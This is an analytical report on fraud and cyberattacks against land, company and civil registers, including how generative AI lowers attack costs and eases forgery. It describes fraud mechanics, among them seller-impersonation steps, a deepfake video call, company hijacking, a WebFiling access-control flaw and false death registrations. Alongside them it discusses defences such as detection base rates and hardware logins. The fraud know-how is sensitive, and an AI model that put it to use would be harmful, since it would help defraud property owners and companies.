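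It is less clear whether AI has increased the total number of attacks. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Earlier that month, British officials had said that a surge in newly discovered flaws had not yet led to a matching rise in their exploitation. Both statements can be true if some criminals are using AI for attacks they would have made anyway. The NCSC also said that the tools made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, but gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that none of the weaknesses involved were new.

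### When an attack pays

Lower costs matter because they change which targets are profitable. For someone who wants money, an attack is worth trying when

p × V > C

where p is the chance of success, V is the gain if it succeeds, and C is the cost of the attempt.

Suppose a hypothetical attacker has a 5% chance of extorting $200,000 from a small registry, for an expected gain of $10,000. If the attempt takes weeks of skilled work and costs $50,000, the attacker expects to lose $40,000 and should choose another target. If automation cuts the cost to $2,000, the attacker expects to make a profit of $8,000.

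Rearranging the formula shows how much the range of targets widens. An attack pays only if V is greater than C / p when the chance p is fixed at 5%, or if p is greater than C / V when the gain V is fixed at $200,000.

| Cost of an attempt | Smallest gain that pays, at a 5% chance | Lowest chance that pays, for a $200,000 gain |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $1 million | 25% |
| $2,000 | $40,000 | 1% |

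At the higher cost, a registry is safe from this kind of criminal if it keeps the attacker's chance of success below 25%, but at the lower cost it has to keep that chance below 1%. A registry where the chance is between 1% and 25% therefore becomes a worthwhile target when the cost falls, even if its defences stay the same.

An attacker can also try many registries. Twenty attempts at $2,000 each cost $40,000, compared with $1 million at the old price. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, twenty should produce one success on average. If the attempts are also independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

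The $168 from AISI's test is too low a value for C because it covers only the use of the AI model, in a test where every run succeeded. A real extortionist also has to find victims, rent servers, negotiate, launder the money and risk prison, and AI does not remove those expenses and risks. V is uncertain too. A small office may have no money for a ransom, or the law may forbid it to pay, and then even a cheap attack is unprofitable unless the attacker can sell the stolen data. The economic model is therefore better for showing the direction of change than for predicting how many registries criminals will attack.

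### Small registries and state attackers

Being small used to give a county recorder's office or a town's civil registry some protection, because a skilled criminal could usually make more money by spending the same weeks on another target. That protection weakens as AI reduces the work involved, and small offices rarely have other strong defences. The NCSC warned in *Cyber chief* (2026), a press release on its annual review, that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed to AI that can uncover longstanding weaknesses, and that description would fit many small registries.

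If counties rent software from a large supplier, the supplier can probably afford better security than a single county, which lowers p, but a break-in there may put pressure on hundreds of offices at once, which raises V. The Cott Systems outage showed that many counties can lose access to their records at the same time.

The formula does not describe a government that wants to destroy another country's registers, because such an attacker gains disruption, not money. A cost of $50,000 would hardly deter it. If Russian military intelligence did attack Ukraine's registers, as Ukraine's security service suspects, cheaper tools would not have changed its motive. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly argues that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. A state has a limited number of skilled hackers, and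 automation could let the same team attack a country's land, civil and company registers at the same time.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

AI could threaten registries with the same weaknesses as Romania's, because simple attacks are the easiest to automate. One can reasonably argue that it changes little for them, since a more capable attacker is hardly necessary if a person can get in through an old flaw and reused passwords. Dan Cîmpean, who directs Romania's cybersecurity agency, said the attack there was not very complex, which is a good reason not to blame AI for it.

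Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws before attackers do. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. He said the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on many servers, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month. He credited AI with making this faster than ever, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

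A registry could use an AI model to search its own software for flaws. Its staff have the source code, know how the systems fit together and can test a repair, whereas an outsider usually has to guess. ANCPI has lost part of that advantage because its attacker stole the source code of e-Terra. Anyone who buys the code can now search it with an AI model, so the agency has a strong reason to search it first.

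Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. For example, an attacker who crashes a land registry's server while trying an exploit can try again, but a registry that installs a faulty update may stop every property sale in the country. Its staff therefore have to test the update and plan for an interruption. The more fixes software companies release, the more of this work a small IT team has to do. Until the team installs a published fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw.

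After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less of their equipment to the internet and to install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A registry can often reduce its exposure, because its payment site has to be public but its administrator's console does not. Installing fixes within hours is much harder for an agency that, like ANCPI, has no maintenance contract for some of its components.

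## Forged documents and impersonated owners in land registration

In seller-impersonation fraud, a criminal poses as a property's owner, sells the property to a real buyer and disappears with the money. The criminal doesn't need to break into the registry, because the registry makes the false entry through its normal procedure. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, voices and video on request, makes several of the necessary forgeries cheaper, but the fraud also works without it.

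### How a fraudster sells someone else's land

The fraudster first looks for a property whose owner is unlikely to notice a sale. Vacant land was the most common target in the *Seller Impersonation Fraud Study* (2026), a survey by the American Land Title Association, the trade body for US title insurers. An empty plot has no occupant to question a surveyor's visit, and public websites often show who owns it. Properties with absent or recently deceased owners, and properties without a mortgage, were also common targets. AI can speed up the search by sorting and combining public ownership records, but a patient person can do the same by hand, so AI probably matters more at another step.

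Next the fraudster assumes the owner's identity. According to the FBI's public warning *Protect Your Property from Illegal Sales Through Parcel Owner Impersonation* (2026), criminals create fake driving licences or passports, new email addresses and internet phone numbers. They get the owner's personal details from public websites, data brokers, phishing or stolen data. The warning describes the whole scheme without mentioning AI.

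Image generators reduce the skill needed to make the fake licence. In *Do You Own Property?*, advice from AARP, an American organisation for older people, Tom Cronkright says criminals can use AI to create convincing identity documents. He co-founded CertifID, which sells protection against property fraud, so he has a commercial interest in the warning. But the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), a summary of complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, also describes AI-made content as easier to produce and harder to detect.

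The same tools can produce supporting papers, such as a tax bill or an old deed. The FBI knows of one case in which criminals used a fictitious deed to convince estate agents, though it does not say how they made it. Forgers may not need to imitate the owner's signature closely, because a lawyer who has never met the owner may have only the forged licence to compare it with.

The fraudster then needs professionals to treat the sale as genuine. An estate agent finds a buyer. In much of the US, a title company checks the ownership, holds the buyer's money and prepares the documents, while in England conveyancers do most of this work. The fraudster avoids meeting them, perhaps claiming to be ill or travelling, and presses for a quick sale. Because the fraudster communicates mostly in writing, a text generator can help one with poor English send fluent replies and keep several sales going at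 once.

Each professional in a sale may also trust the one before them. ALTA describes a Florida title company that nearly lost $110,000 on a vacant lot. The listing had come from an estate agent the company knew and trusted, but the agent had dealt with the "seller" only online.

An American deed normally also needs a notary, a licensed witness who checks the signer's identity. In France or Germany, a notary is a lawyer who draws up the deed. Fraudsters in America often supply their own notary. WRE News' *Study* (2024) reported on an earlier ALTA survey in which the most common notary problems were fake credentials (43%) and real credentials used without the notary's permission (31%). A notary's stamp is an image on paper, so software that can imitate a licence can also imitate a stamp.

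AI adds little at the registration step, because by then the fraudster has deceived the people the registry relies on. Most American county offices only record deeds, so some fraudsters skip the sale and file a deed themselves. AARP describes a couple in Tampa, Florida, who were living elsewhere while builders renovated their house. Two people transferred the house out of the couple's name by filing a quitclaim deed, a simple form that families often use to transfer property without a sale. A security camera helped the police find the two people. AARP mentions no use of AI in the case.

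Finally, the fraudster has to collect the money. In the scheme the FBI describes, the fraudster, posing as the seller, asks for it to go to an accomplice, a lawyer in another state. Florida Realtors (2025), a trade association, warned of a variant in which the fraudster also impersonates the title company, copying its website and opening a bank account in its name with a tax number from Florida's company register. The fraudster could also use a cloned voice to "confirm" the account details over the phone. The National Association of Realtors' *Consumer Guide Spotting Deepfake Scams in Real Estate* advises buyers to speak to the recipient on a number they already know, or to meet in person, before sending money.

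### The Florida video call

In 2024 a fraudster used an AI-generated video to impersonate the owner of a vacant lot in Hallandale Beach, Florida. The supposed seller, "Margaret McCartney", claimed to be deaf and live out of state, so she dealt with everyone in writing (Inman, 2024). The buyer and his father, a property broker, asked for proof of identity and received photographs of documents that appeared to match the property records.

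The title company, Florida Title and Trust, was harder to convince. Its president, Lauren Albrecht, told NBC Miami (*‘It is not real’*) that the first red flag was a West Virginia driving licence. Local 10 News (2024) reported that the owner's tax bills went to the Bahamas. Albrecht asked for a video call.

WSVN reported that the woman on the call looked like the pictures on the licence and passport but did not react when staff said her name or asked her to raise her right hand. Albrecht concluded that she was watching "a video that was clearly not a person". The fraudster had animated a photograph of a missing woman. The company stopped the sale. The buyer nearly lost $52,000, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI.

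The video was probably a prepared clip, since it couldn't respond. With a live face swap, software that puts another face over the fraudster's own, the "seller" could have raised a hand and passed the staff's test. A deaf person might also have ignored the spoken instruction, so a written request would have been fairer, and a failure to respond to it harder to excuse. Albrecht was suspicious before the call because the addresses did not match, and a better video would not have changed that mismatch.

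The AI Incident Database also lists a $255,000 property fraud in which the perpetrators allegedly used generative AI. Two cases are too few to show how common the method is.

### Measured losses and industry surveys

In England and Wales, compensation payments are a reliable but limited measure of the damage. HM Land Registry paid about £933,000, including legal costs, on five claims for fraud and forgery in 2025-26. The largest payment, £580,183, was for a forged transfer of an entire property. These sums are small for a registry with annual revenue of about £500 million.

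However, the registry received nine new fraud claims during the year, worth £6.0 million in total. It will probably pay less, since it settled last year's successful claims of all kinds for under half their maximum recorded value. Compensation can also come late, because an owner may take years to discover a fraud.

The registry reports that it prevented 63 registrations and helped prevent fraudulent applications worth more than £63 million. Both figures may be right, at about £1 million per application, but the repeated number could also be a mistake. After a tip to the registry's fraud line, staff found and cancelled 29 linked applications on properties across London and the South East. The principal offender was sentenced to ten years in prison in April 2025. The registry does not mention AI in that case either.

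The US has no comparable national figure. The FBI's real estate category covers money lost in property investments or in rental and timeshare fraud, which doesn't clearly include stolen deeds. The FBI counted $275.1 million in losses in this category in 2025, from 12,368 complaints. Losses rose 59% from 2024, according to National Mortgage News' *FBI* (2026). In *Latest FBI Cybercrime Report Shows Real Estate Fraud Losses Rising* (2026), ALTA cited the increase as a reason to keep its industry's checks.

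Only 115 of those complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $2.7 million. The FBI applies the AI label when a complaint refers to AI, so the label misses victims who didn't notice that AI was used and may include some who wrongly suspected it. A Senate spending proposal may lead to better figures. In November 2026, ALTA (2026) announced that the proposal would direct the FBI to cover deed fraud and seller impersonation in a dedicated section of its annual report.

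InsuranceNewsNet put the average title insurance claim for fraud and forgery at $143,000. ALTA's *Study* drew on nearly 162,000 claims under policies issued between 2014 and 2023. Fraud made up 23% of claims on lenders' policies, and forgery 16%. Insurers' records are better evidence than opinions, but they leave out uninsured owners and cover many frauds besides seller impersonation.

The most dramatic figures come from surveys. In ALTA's 2026 study, 59% of firms reported at least one seller-impersonation attempt in the previous calendar year, up from 28% in the 2024 survey. The share with an attempt in the previous month rose from 19% to 45%. An increase is plausible, but its size is doubtful. The new survey, sponsored by CertifID, had 245 responses, compared with 783 for ALTA's *Seller Impersonation Fraud Study Report* (2024). ALTA's invitation (2026) was open to any title professional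 and described the fraud as a growing threat, so people who had recently dealt with a case had more reason to answer.

The survey's cost figures are based on even fewer answers. If each respondent represented one firm, about 145 firms had seen an attempt, and about 36 of them (a quarter) reported a paid claim. Of those that also disclosed their average cost, half, or at most 18 firms, put it above $100,000.

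ALTA's *Study Finds One in Four Buyers Targeted by Wire Fraud* (2026) publicised CertifID's own research. The headline concerns a different crime, in which criminals divert a payment, and a buyer who is targeted does not necessarily lose money.

### Why a good detector raises mostly false alarms

A registry could run every incoming document through software that looks for signs of forgery. Suppose it receives a million applications, 100 of them forged, and the software catches 95% of the forgeries but wrongly flags 1% of the genuine applications.

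| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Genuine | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

The chance that a flagged application is really forged is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

or about one in 106. The detector is fairly accurate, but genuine applications are so much more common that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than hits. Statisticians call the share of forgeries among all applications the base rate.

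A sales demonstration can easily hide this problem. If the same detector is tested on 1,000 forged and 1,000 genuine documents, it raises 950 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so 99% of its alarms are correct. A buyer needs to know the false-alarm rate and apply it to the registry's own mix of forged and genuine applications.

The imbalance is larger at HM Land Registry, which receives 4.6 million applications a year. If the 63 frauds it prevented had been the only ones, this detector would have caught about 60 of them and raised some 46,000 false alarms. Other forgeries presumably got through, but there would have to be hundreds of times as many forgeries for half the alarms to be correct.

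A detector can be worth using even if it raises false alarms. The registry already sends roughly 174,000 requests for further information per million applications, so 10,000 false alarms per million would add only about 6%. That is manageable if each alarm leads to a phone call, but much worse if each one freezes a sale or if caseworkers who have seen a hundred false alarms start dismissing alarms altogether.

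The registry can also screen fewer applications. Suppose 20,000 of the million involve an unmortgaged property with an absent owner, and 80 of the 100 forgeries are in that group. The detector then catches 76 forgeries and wrongly flags about 199 genuine applications, so more than a quarter of its alarms are correct. But the registry misses 24 forgeries instead of five.

The 95% in this example is an assumption, and a real detector's performance could fall as forgers adapt to it. Registries often receive scanned documents, and scanning and compression may hide traces of editing or make a genuine document look altered. Industry surveys are little help in choosing a tool. ALTA found that firms used an average of 5.3 tools they considered helpful and gave the highest ratings to identity verification, direct contact with the seller and multifactor authentication, which requires more than one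 proof of identity. Those ratings don't show how many forgeries a tool missed or how many honest sellers it flagged.

### Checks that do not depend on how a document looks

A modern passport contains a chip with the holder's details and photograph, digitally signed by the issuing state. A phone or reader can verify that signature, so even a perfect AI-made picture of a passport fails the check. But the chip only shows that the passport is genuine. The person presenting it may be a lookalike, or may have obtained a real passport with a false birth record. Nor does the chip show that this particular John Smith is the John Smith who owns the land. American driving licences generally have no equivalent chip, which limits the method in the United States, where much of the reported fraud occurs.

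A lawyer can instead ask the issuing authority whether a document is valid. This check doesn't depend on how convincing the forgery looks, but if it covers only the name and number, it will pass a fake that copies a real licence, just as the forged Mexican tax certificates matched the official data. The check is stronger if the authority also returns the holder's photograph. Looking up a notary's licence will similarly expose invented credentials, but the lawyer can detect the use of a real notary's stolen credentials only by calling the notary on an independently found number.

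If the seller must meet a notary in person, a fraudster has to present someone of about the right age and appearance. An accomplice with a good fake licence may still succeed, and a dishonest notary can defeat the check completely. ALTA advises title companies never to let the seller arrange the notary. NC Realtors' *Preventing Seller Impersonation Fraud in Residential and Commercial Transactions* advises agents to assume that a seller they have not met is a scammer until they have proof otherwise.

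Online notarisation replaces the in-person meeting with a video session on a platform that, according to AARP, must have a third party authenticate the signer by more than one method. This is much stronger than an ordinary video call like the one in Florida, but a fraudster with the owner's stolen data and a live face swap may pass these checks. England's qualified electronic signatures also rely on remote identity checks and face a similar risk. Nationwide Building Society has become the first lender to submit a mortgage application signed with one.

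Contacting the real owner can expose a fraud without anyone having to spot a forged document. The FBI recommends that buyers send a certified letter to the address in the land tax records. In the Florida case, a letter to the Bahamas might have ended the fraud before anyone arranged a video call. The method fails if the owner has moved without updating the address or has died, and recently deceased owners are common targets.

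HM Land Registry's free Property Alert service automatically notifies owners of applications to change their record, so they can object. It had more than 900,000 active accounts by the end of 2025-26, up 14.6% in a year, but the register has over 27 million titles. Even if each account covered several properties, most titles would have no alert.

The timing of alerts also limits their benefit. In England, payment normally comes before the application, so an alert about the application may save the owner's title but come too late to save the buyer's money. Many American counties send a notice only after recording the deed. The US Federal Trade Commission makes the same objection to "title lock insurance", a commercial product that, despite its name, only tells owners about a transfer after it has happened.

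An English owner can also ask for a restriction, an entry that prevents the registry from registering a sale until a stated condition is met. One common form requires a conveyancer to certify that the person who signed the deed is the registered owner. Unlike an alert, a restriction works even if the owner doesn't read their email. But a conveyancer whom the fraudster has deceived may sign the certificate in good faith. The restriction is also visible on the public register, so the fraudster may just target a different property.

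A waiting period gives the other defences time to work. If the buyer's lawyer had to hold the money for two weeks after writing to the owner's recorded address, an owner abroad would have a chance to reply. Fraudsters press for quick sales partly because they fear discovery. However, a delay alone does not prove that the seller is the owner, and it does not help an owner who never receives the letter. It also delays every honest seller, so a registry might reserve it for vacant or unmortgaged property.

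### Opening the English register

On 27 October 2026 the government opened a consultation on making land ownership data easier to obtain. The register is already public, but most titles can only be bought one at a time, as a £7 PDF. The main exception is the 16% of titles that corporate bodies own, for which the registry publishes ownership data in bulk.

HM Land Registry's *New consultations launched on future of fees and access to data* (2026) proposes giving everyone free, mappable data on who owns the vast majority of land and letting them inspect the detailed titles to that land for free. Most ordinary homes would be excluded from this public access. Public bodies would get free access to every title, as would researchers and journalists who could show a public-interest purpose and meet conditions on safe use.

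The government would separate homes from other land mainly by size. According to Who Owns England?'s *Centuries of secrecy about who owns our land could soon end* (2026), by a campaigner for open data, the options for the size limit range from 0.5 to 10 hectares. About 22.3 million of the 24 million registered parcels are smaller than half a hectare, but they cover only 5.5% of the registered land. Buying the titles for the other 1.7 million parcels now would cost £11.9 million. The campaigner favours the half-hectare limit because it would reveal who owns nearly all the land while leaving out most homes.

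That limit protects homeowners' privacy better than it protects landowners from fraud. Fraudsters in America target vacant land most often, and many large English parcels are fields or woods where nobody lives. A £7 fee hardly deters someone who has already chosen a victim, but it makes searching thousands of titles for one without a mortgage expensive. Free inspection would remove that expense. A higher threshold would protect more medium-sized plots but would also hide more of the ownership that the reform is meant to reveal.

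In August, HM Land Registry (2026) announced that it would add standard property identifiers to its published sale prices, so that users can match them with other data. This helps researchers and lenders, but it may also help a fraudster build a profile of a property.

Secrecy also means that fewer people can spot a wrong entry and buyers have less information to question a seller with. The government could publish owners and boundaries in bulk but require users to identify themselves before seeing whether a property has a mortgage. Journalists could then still find out who owns an estate, while a fraudster looking for unmortgaged land would leave a record of the search. HM Land Registry (2026) is also consulting, until 22 December, on powers to restrict access where there is evidence of a significant risk of harm.

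## False filings in company and civil registers

To sell someone else's house, a fraudster usually has to deceive an estate agent, a lawyer and a buyer, but replacing a company's director or registering a death can take only a login and a short form. The false entry looks the same as a true one. The published accounts of the cases below do not mention AI, but automation could make similar frauds easier to repeat.

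### Why company registers check so little

Company registers mostly publish what companies report about themselves. In Britain, companies have to file information that their creditors can read in return for limited liability, which means that owners usually lose only what they invested if the company fails. Traditionally, filing false information was a crime, but the registry did not have to check whether each filing was true.

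Volume is another reason. Companies House accepted 16.5 million filings in the year to March 2026, or about 45,000 a day, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). Most filings are routine, and businesses want them on the register quickly.

Until March 2024 the registry also had to accept a document that was complete and in the right form, even if staff doubted the contents. In 2013 Kevin Brewer, who ran a company-formation business, registered a firm with Vince Cable as a director to show that false details would be accepted. Cable was the minister responsible for Companies House and did not know about the filing. Brewer had exposed the weakness openly, but the authorities prosecuted him, and in 2018 a court ordered him to pay more than £12,000.

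### Steps in a company hijack

In a company hijack, a fraudster takes control of an existing company on paper. An established company has years of accounts, while a newly formed one has no credit record. The fraudster can read those accounts on the register for free. A fraudster who wants land can also consult HM Land Registry's published bulk data on property owned by corporate bodies.

Next the fraudster needs to file as the company. To change a company's details on WebFiling, the registry's online service, users ordinarily need the company's number and its authentication code, according to *Companies House issues security statement regarding WebFiling security issue* (2026) by ICAS, a professional body for accountants. The number is public, so only the code is secret. The registry normally posts the code to the company's registered office, where a thief or dishonest employee may get hold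 of it. Fraudsters have also used paper forms, which need a signature but no code. Companies can ask the registry to refuse the main paper forms by joining PROOF, a free scheme.

The first false filing may change only the company's registered office, so that official letters go to an address the fraudster controls and the real directors never see them. Another filing appoints a new director and perhaps removes the old ones. The fraudster then has an official record to show a bank, and can write board minutes that authorise the new director to borrow money or sell assets.

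Neidle (2026), a tax lawyer, reported in *Companies House flaw exposed five million directors and enabled company hijacking* that, according to security experts, an organised group might exploit this by picking about 20 small companies a week and borrowing £50,000 in the name of each. The loans would bring in £1 million a week, and banks might take some time to notice anything beyond ordinary fraud. If a company owns a warehouse, the false director could instead sign a transfer of the warehouse, and a conveyancer who checked the company register would find the director's name there.

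The entry only publicises an appointment, so the company can argue that the loan or sale does not bind it. But first it has to discover the filing, get it removed and deal with a lender who has already paid out.

### What the 2023 Act changed

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave the registry a duty to promote an accurate register. Since March 2024 its staff have been able to query a filing, ask for evidence and reject the filing if the answer doesn't satisfy them. They can also remove misleading material and add a warning note to a company's record.

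In 2025-26 Companies House stopped 26,797 suspicious filings, up from 10,588 the year before. The increase could mean better detection, more fraud or both. Of the filings stopped in 2025-26, 17,241 concerned existing companies, which would include any attempted hijacks, and 9,556 were applications to form new companies. The stopped filings equalled only 0.16% of the number the registry accepted.

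The earlier rules seem to have let in a lot of false material. In one year of cleaning up old entries, staff removed 22,900 documents containing inaccurate or misleading information. They also redacted personal details from 77,900 incorporation documents that had used them without the person's consent.

The Act's largest change was identity verification, which became compulsory on 18 November 2025 for directors and people with significant control. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) defines PSCs as people who own or control a company, for example by holding more than 25% of its shares or votes. Most people verify their identity through GOV.UK One Login, the government's shared login service, and receive a personal code to link to each company role they hold. An accountant or solicitor authorised by the registry can verify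 their identity instead.

Existing directors had a year to comply with the identity verification requirement. When that year ended, Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reported that around 90% of live companies had complied and that the registry had verified more than 12 million appointments. The number of people verified is lower, because one person can hold several appointments. Verification also led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data.

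Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, gave more exact figures for 11 November, when 88.1% of companies had met the requirements linked to their annual confirmation statement and 11.4% were on a route to compliance or enforcement. The registry aims to have every company in one of those two groups by March 2027. The two groups already covered 99.5% of companies, but more than one company in ten, or over half a million on a register of about 5.5 million, had still not verified everyone it should.

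Enforcement has started, with the first prosecutions reported in September 2026 in the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). Most of the evidence on the reforms comes from the registry itself, but *Reforms to Companies House*, a study by the government's auditor, the National Audit Office, will examine how well the registry is carrying them out. The study was still in progress in August.

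Identity verification makes it harder to appoint an invented director or use a stranger's name. It applies to directors and controllers, but the registry has not yet extended it to everyone who files on a company's behalf. A hijacker with a stolen authentication code may therefore be able to change a company's registered office without proving who they are.

A hijacker can also pay a real person to act as the director. In March 2026, Companies House discovered that criminals had approached people in a Northern Irish community on social media, paid them for their personal details and used them to set up fraudulent companies. An identity check can confirm that the person exists, but not that they run the company.

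Verification by outside firms adds another risk. By March 2026, authorised firms had verified 783,000 people, about a fifth of the total. These firms must be based in the UK and have an anti-money-laundering supervisor, and the registry can suspend them. In a separate case, the High Court closed three linked companies after investigators found that more than 11,000 companies had gone onto the register without proper checks. The case shows how many doubtful entries a few careless or dishonest intermediaries can produce, though the three companies may not have been authorised verifiers.

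### The WebFiling flaw of 2025-26

For five months, a hijacker did not need the authentication code. On 12 March 2026 John Hewitt of Ghost Mail, which provides services to other firms, found that a user logged in for one company could open another company's private dashboard. The user asked to file for the other company and, when the site requested that company's code, pressed the browser's back button a few times. When the registry did not respond to him, Hewitt contacted Neidle, who raised the alarm. The registry closed WebFiling at 1:30 p.m. on Friday 13 March and reopened it on Monday morning.

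The site had apparently checked that the user was logged in, but not that they had the right to act for this company. Companies House's *WebFiling issue* (2026) traces the defect to a major update on 11 October 2025. According to *WebFiling security issue* (2026), a note by the law firm HSF Kramer, the update was part of the reforms under the 2023 Act. The reforms were meant to make the register more reliable, but the update made it possible to file for any of some five million companies.

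The flaw exposed directors' and controllers' home addresses and full dates of birth, along with companies' registered email addresses. It did not expose passwords or the passport data from identity checks. A user could also submit new filings for another company, such as accounts or a change of director, but could not alter documents already on file.

It is less clear whether anyone used the flaw to change the register. On 17 March, Companies House said in its *Email to registered companies about the WebFiling security issue* (2026) that it had no confirmed reports of improper access or changes. By 8 April it had found "a very small number" of instances of unauthorised access or attempted changes, which it believed were linked. In July it described the overall impact as very low, and the data protection regulator closed its case. Companies House did not confirm in any of these statements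 that an unauthorised change reached the register.

Hewitt had tried, with Neidle's permission, to change Neidle's details in a limited liability partnership. The site issued a submission number, but the change had not appeared by 16 March. Neidle thought the registry might have blocked that particular change.

Neidle criticised the registry for stressing that only a logged-in user could exploit the flaw, because anyone could get a login by forming a company for £100. The security experts Neidle consulted thought criminals had very likely discovered the flaw. The registry's later findings are evidence against widespread abuse, provided its logs recorded every visit to another company's dashboard.

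The site sent the confirmation email for the test to Hewitt, who had made the filing, and not to Neidle, whose details he was changing, so it would not have warned a real victim.

### Preventive control in the European Union

EU Directive 2025/25 requires an official, a court or a notary to examine a limited company's founding documents before the company is formed, and to examine any later amendments to them. The examiner must confirm, among other things, that the documents meet the formal requirements and contain no obvious irregularities. Member states must write these rules into national law by 31 July 2027 and apply them from 1 August 2028.

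This control is better suited to stopping doubtful new companies than to stopping hijacks of existing ones. A company can usually replace a director without amending its founding documents, so whether anyone examines that filing depends on national law. In Germany, for example, a notary has to certify the application to register a new managing director.

The British system lets people file directly and uses software and staff to pick out suspicious cases. This is cheaper and faster for honest companies, but a convincing false filing may reach the register without anyone reading it. Fraudsters can deceive notaries too, as they did in the land cases, but having to get past a notary every time makes it harder to hijack 20 companies a week.

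### How a birth or death entry spreads

Other offices act on a birth or death entry without repeating the registrar's check. Parents use a birth certificate to claim benefits and apply for a child's passport, and the child may later use it to get an adult passport. A false birth entry can therefore lead to a genuine passport, with a valid chip, in the name of someone who does not exist.

When a death is registered in the United States, the state registry reports it to the Social Security Administration, which stops the person's benefits and passes the information to other agencies. Relatives use the death certificate to claim life insurance and settle the estate. A false entry may release money to a fraudster or free the "dead" person from a debt. If the person recorded as dead had no part in the fraud, they may find their pension stopped and their bank account frozen, and then have to prove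 to each office that they are alive.

### Jesse Kipf's false death

In January 2023 Jesse Kipf, of Somerset, Kentucky, registered his own death in Hawaii. He logged in to the state's death registry system with the username and password of a doctor living in another state, according to *Pulaski County man sentenced cyber intrusion and aggravated identity theft*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Kentucky.

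Kipf opened a case for his own death, filled in the death certificate worksheet, assigned himself as the medical certifier, and certified the death with the doctor's digital signature. KTVZ's *Man who faked own death by hacking into death registry* reported that many government databases then listed him as dead. The system had treated Kipf as the doctor throughout, and there was no forged document to examine.

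He admitted that he had forged his own death certificate partly to avoid child support. He owed more than $116,000. CyberScoop's *Kentucky man gets 81 months in prison for cyber fraud* reported that he had used several doctors' credentials to get into the registries of Hawaii, Arizona and Vermont. He also broke into other government and company networks and tried to sell access to them on the dark web, according to The Record's *Man who hacked Hawaii state registry to forge his own death certificate*. In August 2024 a judge sentenced him to 81 months in prison for computer fraud and aggravated identity theft.

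The attempted sales matter because a buyer could have used such a login against a different victim. A doctor who uses the system only occasionally may not notice that someone else has logged in.

### Chris Rock's demonstration

Chris Rock, an Australian security researcher, described a way to register a false death without stealing a login. He said at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas in August 2015 that he took up the subject after a Melbourne hospital mistakenly sent death notices for about 200 living patients.

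Online death registration in parts of the United States required a doctor to certify the cause of death and a funeral director to supply the personal details. Rock showed that an impostor could apply for a doctor's account using details from public sources, such as the doctor's name and licence number. Checks on people claiming to be funeral directors were also weak. Rock described similar gaps in birth registration that could let someone register a child who did not exist.

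Kipf took over accounts that belonged to real doctors, while Rock's method would open a new account in a real doctor's name. Better passwords would not prevent Rock's method, so the registry would have to check applicants more carefully, for example by calling the doctor on a number from the medical licensing board. Rock's findings are more than a decade old, and registries may have tightened these checks since.

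### What automation adds

In each of these frauds, someone who has valid credentials, or has found a way to be treated as if they did, submits a plausible form. The registry's software records an authorised user, a complete form and a correct date, so a later reviewer sees an ordinary file.

Automation makes it easier to submit many such forms. Ordinary scripts can fill them in without AI, and the intermediaries behind the 11,000 British companies may have employed people to do it. Fees can discourage some bulk filing. Forming 11,000 companies at today's £100 each would cost £1.1 million, compared with £132,000 at the £12 online fee that applied until 2024. But reporting a change of director to Companies House is free, so fees do not deter hijackers.

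Generative AI could make bulk false filings harder to recognise. Careless fraudsters reuse the same address, business description or accounts, and software can detect the repetition. A language model can write a different description for every company and keep each company's sales, staff numbers and website consistent across documents. It can do the same for a false birth registration, where the parents' details, the midwife's report and later letters all have to agree.

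AI cannot backdate a filing, because the registry records when it arrives. A fraudster who wants a company with ten years of history has to wait ten years, buy one or hijack one. As convincing new companies become easier to create, lenders may put more weight on a company's age, which would make old, inactive companies more attractive to hijackers.

Registries can use automation too. Companies House has tried using AI and machine learning to pick out risky filings, although, like a land registry, it would have to handle many false alarms. Liang (2026) reported in *Companies House gains access to UK's National Fraud Database* that Companies House has also joined that database, run by the fraud prevention body Cifas. Shared data can reveal links between filings that would look unrelated to a registry using only its own records.

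### Controls that match the mechanism

A registry can ask for better proof of who is filing, require someone else's agreement, slow down bulk filing or warn the people affected. The table shows how much each measure would help in the cases above.

| Control | Hijack with a stolen code | WebFiling flaw | Kipf's stolen login | Account opened in a doctor's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware-bound login | Prevents it if the device replaces the code | No help | Prevents it | No help |
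| Second approver | Prevents it if an existing director must agree | Helps if approval takes place outside the site | Prevents it if the approver is independent | Prevents it if the approver is independent |
| Limit on filing rates | Limits repetition | Limits repetition | No help with a single death | Limits repetition |
| Notice to the person affected | Gives early warning | Gives early warning if it goes to the company | Works only if it goes to the doctor | Works if it reaches the real doctor or the living "deceased" |

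A hardware-bound login keeps a secret key inside a physical device, such as a security key or a phone. The device proves that it holds the key without revealing it, so a thief who has only the password cannot log in. This would have stopped Kipf unless he had also obtained a doctor's device. However, people lose devices, and if a phone call is enough to get a replacement, a fraudster could get one the same way. Each user also needs a separate account so that logged actions can be traced to one person. When WebFiling moved to One Login, Companies House (2025) told people who shared an account to create their own logins.

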